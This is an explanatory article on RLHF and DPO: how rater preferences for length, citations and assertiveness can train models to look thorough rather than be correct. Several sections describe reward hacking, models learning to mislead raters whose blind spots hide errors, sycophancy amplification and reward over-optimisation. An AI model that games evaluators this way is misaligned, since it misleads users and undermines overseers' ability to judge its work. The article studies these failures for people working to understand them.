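# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the pressure to produce answers that look thorough

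## How language models are trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgments of its answers. Raters compare answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a numerical score. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score highly. Developers use RLHF when nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good, as with most of what people ask a chatbot. The method began with simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI said it had used it to train ChatGPT.

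The model learns only from raters' comparisons of answers. A rater can see at once that an answer is long, confident and full of references, but checking whether it is true may take an hour. A model trained on these judgments may therefore improve faster at looking thorough than at being right.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a model that follows the question "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because quiz questions often appear in lists. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers that people have written to a set of prompts.

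The best documented early case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for this first step (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Imitation is limited, though, because good demonstrations take time to write and each one gives the model a single answer to copy without showing which of two passable answers is better.

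The fine-tuned model produces several answers to one prompt, and a rater, a person paid or recruited to judge them, ranks them from best to worst. For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. Two raters agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time.

The prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, so the raters had to guess what the customers wanted. When helpfulness conflicted with other aims, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in the training data, but in the final evaluation they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Lambert adds that the chosen answer in a pair is only better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong.

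In an invented example, someone asks whether tap water from old lead pipes is safe to drink after boiling. The short answer reads: "Probably not. Boiling kills germs, but I don't think it removes lead. A filter certified for lead should help." All of that is correct. The long answer runs to 300 words under four headings. It explains how lead gets from pipes into water, recommends a certified filter, expresses no uncertainty and cites five sources. It also states that ten minutes of boiling removes most of the lead, citing a public-health page that deals only with germs. That claim is false, because boiling evaporates some of the water and leaves the lead in the pot. The rest of the long answer is correct and much of it is useful, so a rater who has three minutes and knows no chemistry has decent reasons to pick it.

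### The reward model

During training a language model produces far more answers than raters could ever read, so developers fit a stand-in for the raters. A reward model is usually a language model whose output layer, instead of predicting the next word, produces a single number for a prompt and an answer. To connect that number to the raters' choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

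$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the score the reward model gives to answer $y$. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer to the second. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Scores are meaningful only relative to each other, since adding ten to all of them would leave the probabilities unchanged.

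Fitting the model means choosing the parameters that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, training lowers $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ is the one the rater rejected. If seven in ten raters prefer the long answer about lead pipes, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points in the long answer's favour. The formula does not include raters' reasons, so a rater who rejected the long answer because of its false claim counts exactly as much as one who rejected it because they dislike headings.

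Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict people's preferences. They split their raters into five groups, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models picked the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for raters in the training groups and 69.6% for the raters left out. That is close to the rate at which raters agree with one another, so the models had learned more than the quirks of a few individuals. The test did not measure whether the raters' shared preferences were a good guide to accuracy.

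### Optimising the policy

The last step trains the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy: a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The policy answers fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The goal is to maximise

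$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score over prompts $x$ drawn from the set $D$ and answers $y$ drawn from the policy $\pi$. The second term is the KL penalty. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this step, usually the result of supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the answers the policy now gives. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the starting model to raise the score.

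*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for penalizing distance from the starting model. A reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can stray beyond them or collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers. However, the penalty does not separately count falsehood. If the starting model was already fairly likely to write a long, confident answer with a mistake in it, making such answers more likely adds little to the penalty.

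Rafailov and colleagues also showed that the separate reward model is dispensable. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is the starting model reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. In practice nobody can compute it, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can run the other way and express the reward through the policy, as $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Put that into the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy, the starting model and the raters' choices:

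$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises a loss over the recorded pairs, making chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did as well as the older procedure or better. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, but it uses the same human judgments. If seven in ten raters chose the long answer about lead pipes, DPO still learns from those seven choices.

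### Preference training in 2026

RLHF is now one of several training stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models after the initial text prediction, describes supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning by RLHF or DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a number matches the known answer or code passes its tests. In Lambert's rough division, checkable rewards build skill in domains such as mathematics and code, while preference tuning shapes style and the subtler things people want from an answer. He rejects the view that preference tuning is superficial, arguing that presentation affects how well people take in information. Advice about lead pipes falls under preference tuning, since no program can test it.

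The order of the stages varies. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that puts RLHF last. They consider a learned reward for open-ended quality the easiest to game, and running RLHF last limits how long the model is trained against it. They also wanted RLHF to correct the length of the model's answers, which had grown over the earlier stages, including those with checkable rewards, "without a commensurate increase in usefulness". Preference training is therefore not the only source of long answers, and in this recipe it helped shorten them, together with a penalty that cut the score of over-long responses.

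The results fit Lambert's division of labour, because the stage made a judge prefer the model's answers more often but barely changed measured correctness. On Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended prompts for which another language model picks the better answer, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% for hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing. Scores on the team's checks of mathematics and exact instruction-following changed by at most 1.3 points.

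### True, human and proxy reward

"Reward" has meant several things so far. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds. The true reward is what the developers really want, such as a correct answer. The human reward is what raters approve of, usually when working alone and under time pressure. The proxy reward is the automatic score used in training.

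In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, a program earned the true reward if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average. The human reward came from students who had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. In a pilot, the students mostly wrote a few easy tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers defined the proxy reward as passing the two easiest tests. The proxy reward correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between different students' verdicts (0.63). The true reward correlated less well with the students' verdicts, at 0.49.

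Human reward, the score raters give an answer, differs from true reward, the score the answer deserves, because raters miss things. They have limited time and knowledge, so they rely on signs of quality such as length. A rater who picks the longer of two answers about lead pipes only because it looks more thorough creates this gap in a single comparison.

The gap between human and proxy reward arises because the reward model learns from a finite, noisy sample of verdicts and must reduce them to one number. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that the model will tend to rely on features that are easy to learn and that regularly went with approval, such as authoritative tone and formatting. So even if every rater who spotted the false claim about boiling had marked the long answer down, the reward model might still favour its headings.

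Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward. Training exploits the gap between the two, which combines the proxy's departures from human judgment with the raters' own errors. Wen and colleagues point out that when a policy exploits only the proxy, people who read the output can see that it is bad and reject it. When the policy exploits the raters' weaknesses, they can't detect the problem by reading the output. Not every departure from human reward is a fault. For example, the length penalty of Chang and colleagues deliberately changes the reward model's raw score and is meant to bring it closer to what is useful.

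### Why the signs of care deserve some reward

The long answer about lead pipes shows apparent thoroughness: visible signs of care, such as length, detail, structure, assurance and citations, whether or not the content is accurate. Raters can reasonably respond to these signs. A detailed answer can cover a follow-up question that a short one leaves open, and a citation lets the reader check a claim. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is highly critical of what RLHF does to length, but still grants that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise because longer answers can be more informative. Assurance is useful when someone is sure only when right, because it tells the listener which claims to act on. Hedging everything removes that information, and Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's faults.

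Training on raters' judgments has also been accompanied by gains in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, the model it was trained from. On tasks where the answer should draw only on supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These comparisons measure the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so the gains cannot be attributed to the preference stage alone, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than the GPT-3 model of the same size. Still, the results are evidence that a model can be trained to please raters without becoming less truthful.

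A person usually has to do some reading to write 300 words with five references, so the length and references are evidence of that reading. A language model can produce these signs of thoroughness with or without the work behind them, and Wang and colleagues argue that training drifts towards them because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. Rewarding the signs is reasonable as long as answers that have them are more accurate than answers that don't, but training on them can erode that link.

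To separate an answer's quality from how good it looks, researchers have to vary one while holding the other constant. With the lead-pipe answers, they could correct the one false sentence and leave every heading and citation in place. If raters score the corrected version no higher, their approval did not depend on that claim being true. The reverse test is to keep the claims and remove the headings, confident phrasing and padding. Comparing the short answer directly with the long one changes everything at once, so raters might prefer the long one for its useful detail or for its polish.

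## What people reward when they compare answers

### What a single judgment contains

A rater comparing the two answers about lead pipes has to weigh accuracy, coverage, clarity and tone, then record one choice. An instruction to pick the more "helpful" answer doesn't settle how to weigh them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. They draw on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that people often answer questions without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever they notice most. They grant that when one answer is clearly better, the choice probably reflects a stable preference. The long answer's false claim about boiling makes it clearly worse on one point, but only a rater who notices the error can count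 it against the answer.

Whether raters spot a false claim can matter more than what they value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters care a great deal about accuracy, so 90% of those who spot the false claim in the long answer choose the short one, while 80% of those who miss it choose the long one. If one rater in ten spots the claim, the long answer wins 73% of the comparisons (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). If half of them spot it, the long answer wins 45%. The raters have the same values in both cases, but the reward model learns to favor the long answer in the first and the short answer in the second. By contrast, every rater sees the headings, so even a mild liking for them has its full effect on the data.

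Spotting errors in long answers takes work. Shi, Cheng and colleagues write in *DxHF* (2025) that a rater has to understand the conversation, read both answers in full, match the corresponding parts, go back and forth between them and remember the differences. They built an interface that breaks each answer into short claims and links similar ones. In a study with 160 participants, it raised agreement with reference labels by about 5% and added 18 seconds to each judgment. The labels were popular votes from an older preference dataset, so participants agreed more with other people but didn't necessarily get better at finding mistakes.

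Reported times for a comparison vary widely. Lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes in *JudgmentBench* (2026). In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), comparing two long answers to deliberately difficult queries took about seven minutes, which is still not long for looking up five references.

Commercial data workers describe tighter limits. In a survey of US data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published by the Communications Workers of America, more than half of those whose tasks came with an estimated time felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. About 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The union has a stake in the matter, and the survey covers data work in general. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews annotators' working conditions but acknowledges that direct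 evidence from preference ranking "remains limited". Some ratings may not be used in training at all. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google said that its quality raters' feedback helps it measure its systems and does not directly affect its models.

It isn't clear that more time would be enough. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed suggested annotations containing planted errors. Those who spent longer were more accurate overall, but they also "corrected" more annotations that were already right. When finding the error required a conceptual grasp of the rules, accuracy was only 31%. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), time and accuracy were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.099). We can't infer from these correlations what a longer time limit would do, because people may spend longer on items they find hard.

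### How much factual errors lower a score

An early attempt to find out what goes into an overall score came from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They collected 900 texts: news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by four language models or taken from human-written references. One group of online workers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether it contained each of ten types of error:

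- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- claims to be a person or to do things a chatbot can't
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

The researchers then fitted a Lasso regression, which predicts the overall score from the ten error types and gives zero weight to those that add little to the prediction. Each weight estimates how far the score falls when that error is present. Six types had nonzero weights, and refusal had the largest. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request also lowered the score, but by much less. The four types with zero weight were also the rarest, each occurring in under 1% of texts, so the result doesn't mean that raters are indifferent to harmful content.

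Workers agreed more closely about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64), which are harder to spot and may take a search to find. Hosking and colleagues paid them 30 pence to score a pair of texts and 60 pence to check a pair for errors, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour. These figures imply that workers typically spent under a minute and a half giving a pair overall scores, and under three minutes checking both texts for every type of error on the list. The instructions for error checking told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

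The low weight for factual errors could therefore have several causes. Workers giving overall scores may have noticed the errors and not minded much, or they may have missed them. The error labels are also unreliable, and a regression tends to understate the importance of anything measured unreliably. The first two explanations have the same effect on training, because in both cases errors barely lower the score. They need different remedies, though, because better fact-checking tools won't help raters who don't care about the facts.

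### First impressions spread to other judgments

Asking workers to mark each kind of error separately doesn't make their judgments independent. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included texts that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers correctly rated these lower more than 97% of the time, but they were also more likely to mark them as factually wrong and as self-contradictory. Neither fault depends on the prompt, and the instructions asked workers to judge facts regardless of what the request said. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgments of separate qualities. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers formed an opinion of the whole text first and then found errors to match.

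Checking for specific errors also affected the overall scores. Workers who had gone through the error list gave overall scores that tracked the errors more closely than those of people who had never seen the list. Asking raters to look for particular things just before they choose an answer can therefore change what their choice measures.

Expert raters may also be subject to halo effects. In *SurveyLens* (2026), specialists compared machine-written literature surveys on outline, content and references. Their verdicts on content matched their verdicts on outline 69.4% of the time and their verdicts on references 55.6% of the time. Section titles and headings may have swayed the judgments of content, but surveys with better outlines may also have better content, and the agreement figures can't distinguish these explanations.

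### Errors in assertive answers

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the style of the answers. They added instructions to the prompts for 1,500 new texts, telling a model to be cautious and uncertain, to be authoritative and persuasive, to use simple words as if speaking to a child, or to use technical language as if it were an expert. Workers saw the texts but not the instructions. Style might also affect how many mistakes a text contained, so the three researchers annotated a sample of 300 themselves as a stand-in for the true number. They set refusals aside because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

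The table gives the share of texts marked as containing a factual error.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers missed many errors in every kind of text, and assertive language also led them to misjudge which texts had more. They marked fewer errors in the assertive texts than in the cautious ones, although the researchers had found about twice as many in the assertive texts. Complex language had no such effect. The crowdworkers' error rate hardly changed between simple and complex texts, and the researchers found fewer errors in the complex ones.

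This evidence about detection has clear limits. The researchers who served as experts knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their annotations are "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings". If they divided their 300 texts evenly among the five conditions, each percentage in the right-hand column is based on at most 60 texts, and the difference between 24.6% and 12.5% is roughly 14 texts versus 6. The instructions also changed the content as well as the tone, since cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The experiment's conclusion depends on how far the crowdworkers' error rates fell below the researchers', and that gap grew from 5 percentage points for cautious texts to 22 for authoritative ones.

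Texts that a third group of workers rated as more assertive also tended to get higher overall quality scores. The correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Texts written under the cautious instruction received the worst scores. Hosking and colleagues note that they can't tell whether assertive texts seem better or better texts seem more assertive. This is harder to tell because the question asked workers how "assertive and persuasive" a text was, and a good answer is usually persuasive. Quality scores also rose with length until texts began to repeat themselves.

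The paper's evidence that training makes models more assertive is preliminary, and its heading for that finding includes the word "may". At a given quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, wrote more assertively than Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without the reinforcement learning step. The two models also differed in size, data and much else. A proper test would compare versions of the same model trained with and without the human feedback.

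### Longer explanations of the same answer

Unlike the study by Hosking and colleagues, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text around it. Participants saw a multiple-choice or trivia question, a language model's answer and the model's explanation of that answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Across the experiments, 301 people each judged answers to 40 questions.

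People who read the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often people had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for their answers scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so these probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability that readers didn't get from the explanations.

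In the main experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The third kind had about nine words and gave only the answer and a level of certainty. People had more confidence in an answer when the explanation was longer. The evidence for a difference between long and short explanations was strong, with a Bayes factor of 25, meaning that the data were 25 times more probable if a difference existed than if it didn't. The factor was over 100 for the difference between short explanations and the third kind.

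Longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured no real difference. Longer explanations did make people more confident in right and wrong answers alike. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better at estimating the model's accuracy on it.

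The participants had little else to judge by. On the multiple-choice questions, which they also answered themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. In the trivia version, they were told not to look anything up. A rater who knows the subject, or has time to check, could use a long explanation to find a flaw that a bare answer would hide. Participants also estimated whether a single answer was correct, whereas raters in RLHF choose between two. The experiment shows that longer explanations make readers more likely to believe an answer they can't check, but not how much that belief affects which answer they prefer.

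Studies that vary the presentation in other ways have mixed results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the type of explanation made no substantial difference to how well readers' confidence matched their accuracy. This is compatible with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that readers became more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared people who read answers with people who heard them, and the listeners were less sensitive to length. Since the words were identical, some of the appeal of length must depend on the medium, perhaps because a reader sees at once how long an answer is, while a listener has to sit through it. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a small qualitative study, depth and the number of references raised evaluators' satisfaction even when the quality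 of the answers was doubtful.

### Whether experts do better

Forecasting tournaments allow a test with raters who know the task and answers that can be scored once the outcome is known. Forecasters give probabilities for events such as elections and explain their reasoning. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, analysed 5,190 explanations from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Other forecasters who had worked on the same questions had rated the explanations without seeing the probabilities. People wrote all the explanations, so the results don't depend on any peculiarity of language models.

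The ratings correlated at 0.62 with length (measured as the square root of the word count), but length was practically unrelated to accuracy, at −0.03. When Karvetski and colleagues predicted the ratings from length and 50 patterns of reasoning together, length had the largest weight. Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a poor forecast, yet raters hardly marked it down. They favoured many of the right things, such as concrete reasoning and attention to timing, but misjudged how much weight to give each feature.

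The correlation between ratings and the accuracy of individual forecasts was only 0.07. But single events involve so much luck that even a forecaster's accuracy in the previous season, a well-established indicator of skill, had a correlation of just 0.13 with the accuracy of individual forecasts. When ratings and accuracy were averaged for each forecaster with at least ten rated explanations, the correlation rose to 0.40. Raters also judged how useful an explanation was and how well it applied a training checklist, and a long explanation can be useful even when its author's forecast is wrong. In a later study, people rated how much an explanation helped them revise their own forecast, and the correlation for individual forecasts was 0.19. So these raters could recognise good reasoning to some degree, but they gave long explanations more credit than their accuracy justified.

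For *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) gathered 26,804 comparisons in which more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries chose between two models' medical answers without knowing which model wrote which. The clinicians also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on criteria that included accuracy and harmlessness, with negative scores marking clinically meaningful failures. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

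Part of their argument relies on ranking the models, which is weak evidence because the models were tested on different cases. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, the highest rate in the results table. Models that could read images often had to interpret electrocardiograms, a task on which 89.9% of all responses failed, so their failure rates partly reflect harder cases.

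The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The text refers to 13 models, but the table lists 12. According to the text, some of the most preferred models have negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy, yet no model in the table averages below zero on harmlessness, and the only one below zero on accuracy ranks ninth in preference. A chart reports correlations of −0.61 and −0.64 between preference and the rate of harmlessness failures. Recalculating from the table gives about −0.06, practically no relationship, and adding a thirteenth model could not bring the rank correlation near −0.64. The sign is also ambiguous. A negative correlation would mean that preferred models fail less often if the calculation used preference scores, contrary to the paper's argument, but more often if it used rank numbers, with 1 for the favourite.

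The individual comparisons are better evidence, because both answers respond to the same case. For the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict each choice from different sets of features. They scored the predictions with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a prediction no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Rated accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551, and what the paper calls surface features scored slightly higher, at 0.588. Whether an answer refused or referred the patient to someone else explained almost none of the variation in choices.

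"Surface" is a questionable label for a set made up of length and the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness, because an answer that omits a warning sign is incomplete in a way that could hurt someone. Using all the features together gives 0.731, which is 0.18 higher than accuracy and harmlessness alone and about 0.14 higher than the surface features alone, so most of the predictive power is common to both sets. Good answers may tend to be good in every respect, or clinicians may have rated a favoured answer higher on everything. The same person usually supplied both the choice and the ratings, so a halo effect would produce this overlap.

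Clinicians rarely chose an answer they rated as less accurate (2.1% of comparisons) or less harmless (4.0%) than the alternative. In 39% of comparisons they rated the chosen answer as no more accurate, but nearly all of these were ties. Elhassan and colleagues count these votes as carrying no positive safety signal, though it is sensible to pick the clearer of two equally accurate answers.

These figures count only the errors that clinicians noticed. If a clinician overlooked a wrong dose in a well-organised answer, the accuracy rating and the choice would both favour that answer, and the data would show no conflict between them. Measuring missed errors would require checking the answers independently or planting known errors in them. No laypeople rated the same answers, so the study can't establish how much medical training reduces the influence of presentation.

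## How training turns a small preference for length into long answers

Raters favour longer and more assured answers, often by only a few percentage points in the preference data. After training, a policy that maximises reward can produce such answers far more often than raters chose them. The formulas already given determine how much more often.

### From a narrow majority to most of the output

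Under the usual training objective, the best policy is the starting model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. For two answers to the same prompt, dividing one probability by the other removes the constant $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The Bradley–Terry model supplies the difference in reward. If $y_1$ wins a share $w$ of the comparisons, the best-fitting difference is $\ln\big(w/(1-w)\big)$, so

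$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the starting odds by the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. If $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model writes both answers equally often, the policy gives each answer as often as raters chose it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the power is 10. Singhal and colleagues used 0.04, which gives a power of 25.

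Now suppose that one answer is short and correct and the other is long and wrong. A rater notices the error with probability $q$ and then always picks the short answer. A rater who misses the error picks the long answer with probability $p$. The wrong answer therefore wins $(1-q)p$ of the comparisons, which is more than half whenever

$$q < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

If $p = 0.7$, raters who miss the error choose the long answer seven times in ten, and the threshold is about 0.29. If fewer than 29% of raters notice the error, training pushes the policy towards it.

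With $\beta = 0.1$ and an even start, small differences in how often raters catch a mistake have large effects on the trained policy. At $q = 0.2$, the wrong answer wins 56% of comparisons. Its odds are 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27, and the tenth power of that is about 11, so the trained policy gives the wrong answer about 92% of the time. At $q = 0.3$, when ten more raters in a hundred catch the mistake, the wrong answer wins 49% of comparisons and makes up about 40% of the output. The same training run can therefore make an error less common while spreading another that is only a little harder to spot.

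The result also depends on how often the starting model writes the wrong answer. If it did so one time in ten instead of one in two, the trained policy at $q = 0.2$ would give the wrong answer about 55% of the time. If it did so one time in a hundred, the trained policy would give the wrong answer about 10% of the time.

This calculation assumes that only two answers are possible, that raters who notice the error always reject the answer containing it, and that $q$ and $p$ stay fixed. It also assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' win rate exactly and that training reaches the best policy for the objective. Real training breaks all of these assumptions. For example, developers usually stop before the optimum, which leaves the policy closer to where it began, and a reward model may overstate or understate the raters' preference. The percentages therefore illustrate the mechanism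 but don't predict what any particular model will do.

Hiring more raters of the same kind wouldn't help. Their random mistakes would average out, but the recorded win rate would converge on 56%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes this argument about raters under strain. If strain pushes many judgments in the same direction, averaging won't remove the bias, even when the raters work independently. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and hasn't measured the size of the effect.

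A better reward model wouldn't help either, since the example already assumes a perfect one. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximises reward gives the majority's answer every time. With the penalty, and a starting policy that gives both answers equally often, the formula above predicts that the majority's answer will make up 60% of the output at $\beta = 0.1$ and 73% at $\beta = 0.04$. Xiao and colleagues call it "preference collapse" when the minority's choice practically disappears.

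Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers, so that in theory its output matches the raters' proportions. In their experiment with Llama 2 7B, a measure of the mismatch between the policy and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57. Matching proportions makes sense for questions of taste, such as whether a restaurant should add a vegan dish. For a factual question, it only stops training from enlarging the raters' preference. A policy that matched the raters in the worked example would still give the wrong answer 56% of the time.

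### From preferred answers to a longer average

A real policy chooses among a vast number of answers of every length. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result that covers this case. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false, but the theorem applies to any bounded, measurable feature of an answer. Training raises the average level of a feature exactly when, among the starting model's answers to a prompt, the feature correlates positively with $\exp(r/\beta)$. When the KL penalty is strong and the policy moves only a little, the change is approximately

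$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{feature},\, r)}{\beta}$$

where the covariance measures how far the feature and the reward rise and fall together. (Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse of the quantity that bears that name here.)

By the covariance formula, a slight preference for length can make answers much longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a starting model's answers to some prompt average 100 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model writes), with a standard deviation of 40 and a bell-shaped spread, and that each extra token adds 0.002 to the reward. An answer 40 tokens longer than its rival then leads by 0.08 points and wins 52% of comparisons, which few people looking at the data would call a bias. The covariance formula is exact for a bell curve, and at $\beta = 0.04$ the average length rises by $0.002 \times 40^2 / 0.04 = 80$ tokens, from 100 to 180.

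The covariance doesn't depend on why longer answers score higher, so growth in length is not evidence of reward hacking until someone has checked what the extra words contain.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction of change. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several replies from a model without RLHF and kept the one with the highest reward, a procedure called best-of-N selection. Increasing the number of samples, which optimises more strongly for reward, made agreement more common on prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others. This pattern appeared without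 the unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation that the theorem assumes.

### Reward over-optimisation

Optimisation often improves a model before making it worse, so developers may not notice the problem quickly enough to stop in time. Reward over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

Wang and colleagues review the evidence for this pattern. Gao and colleagues found that the gap between proxy and true reward widens predictably as a policy moves further from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues later found a similar decline in DPO and related methods, sometimes before the first pass through the training data was complete. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

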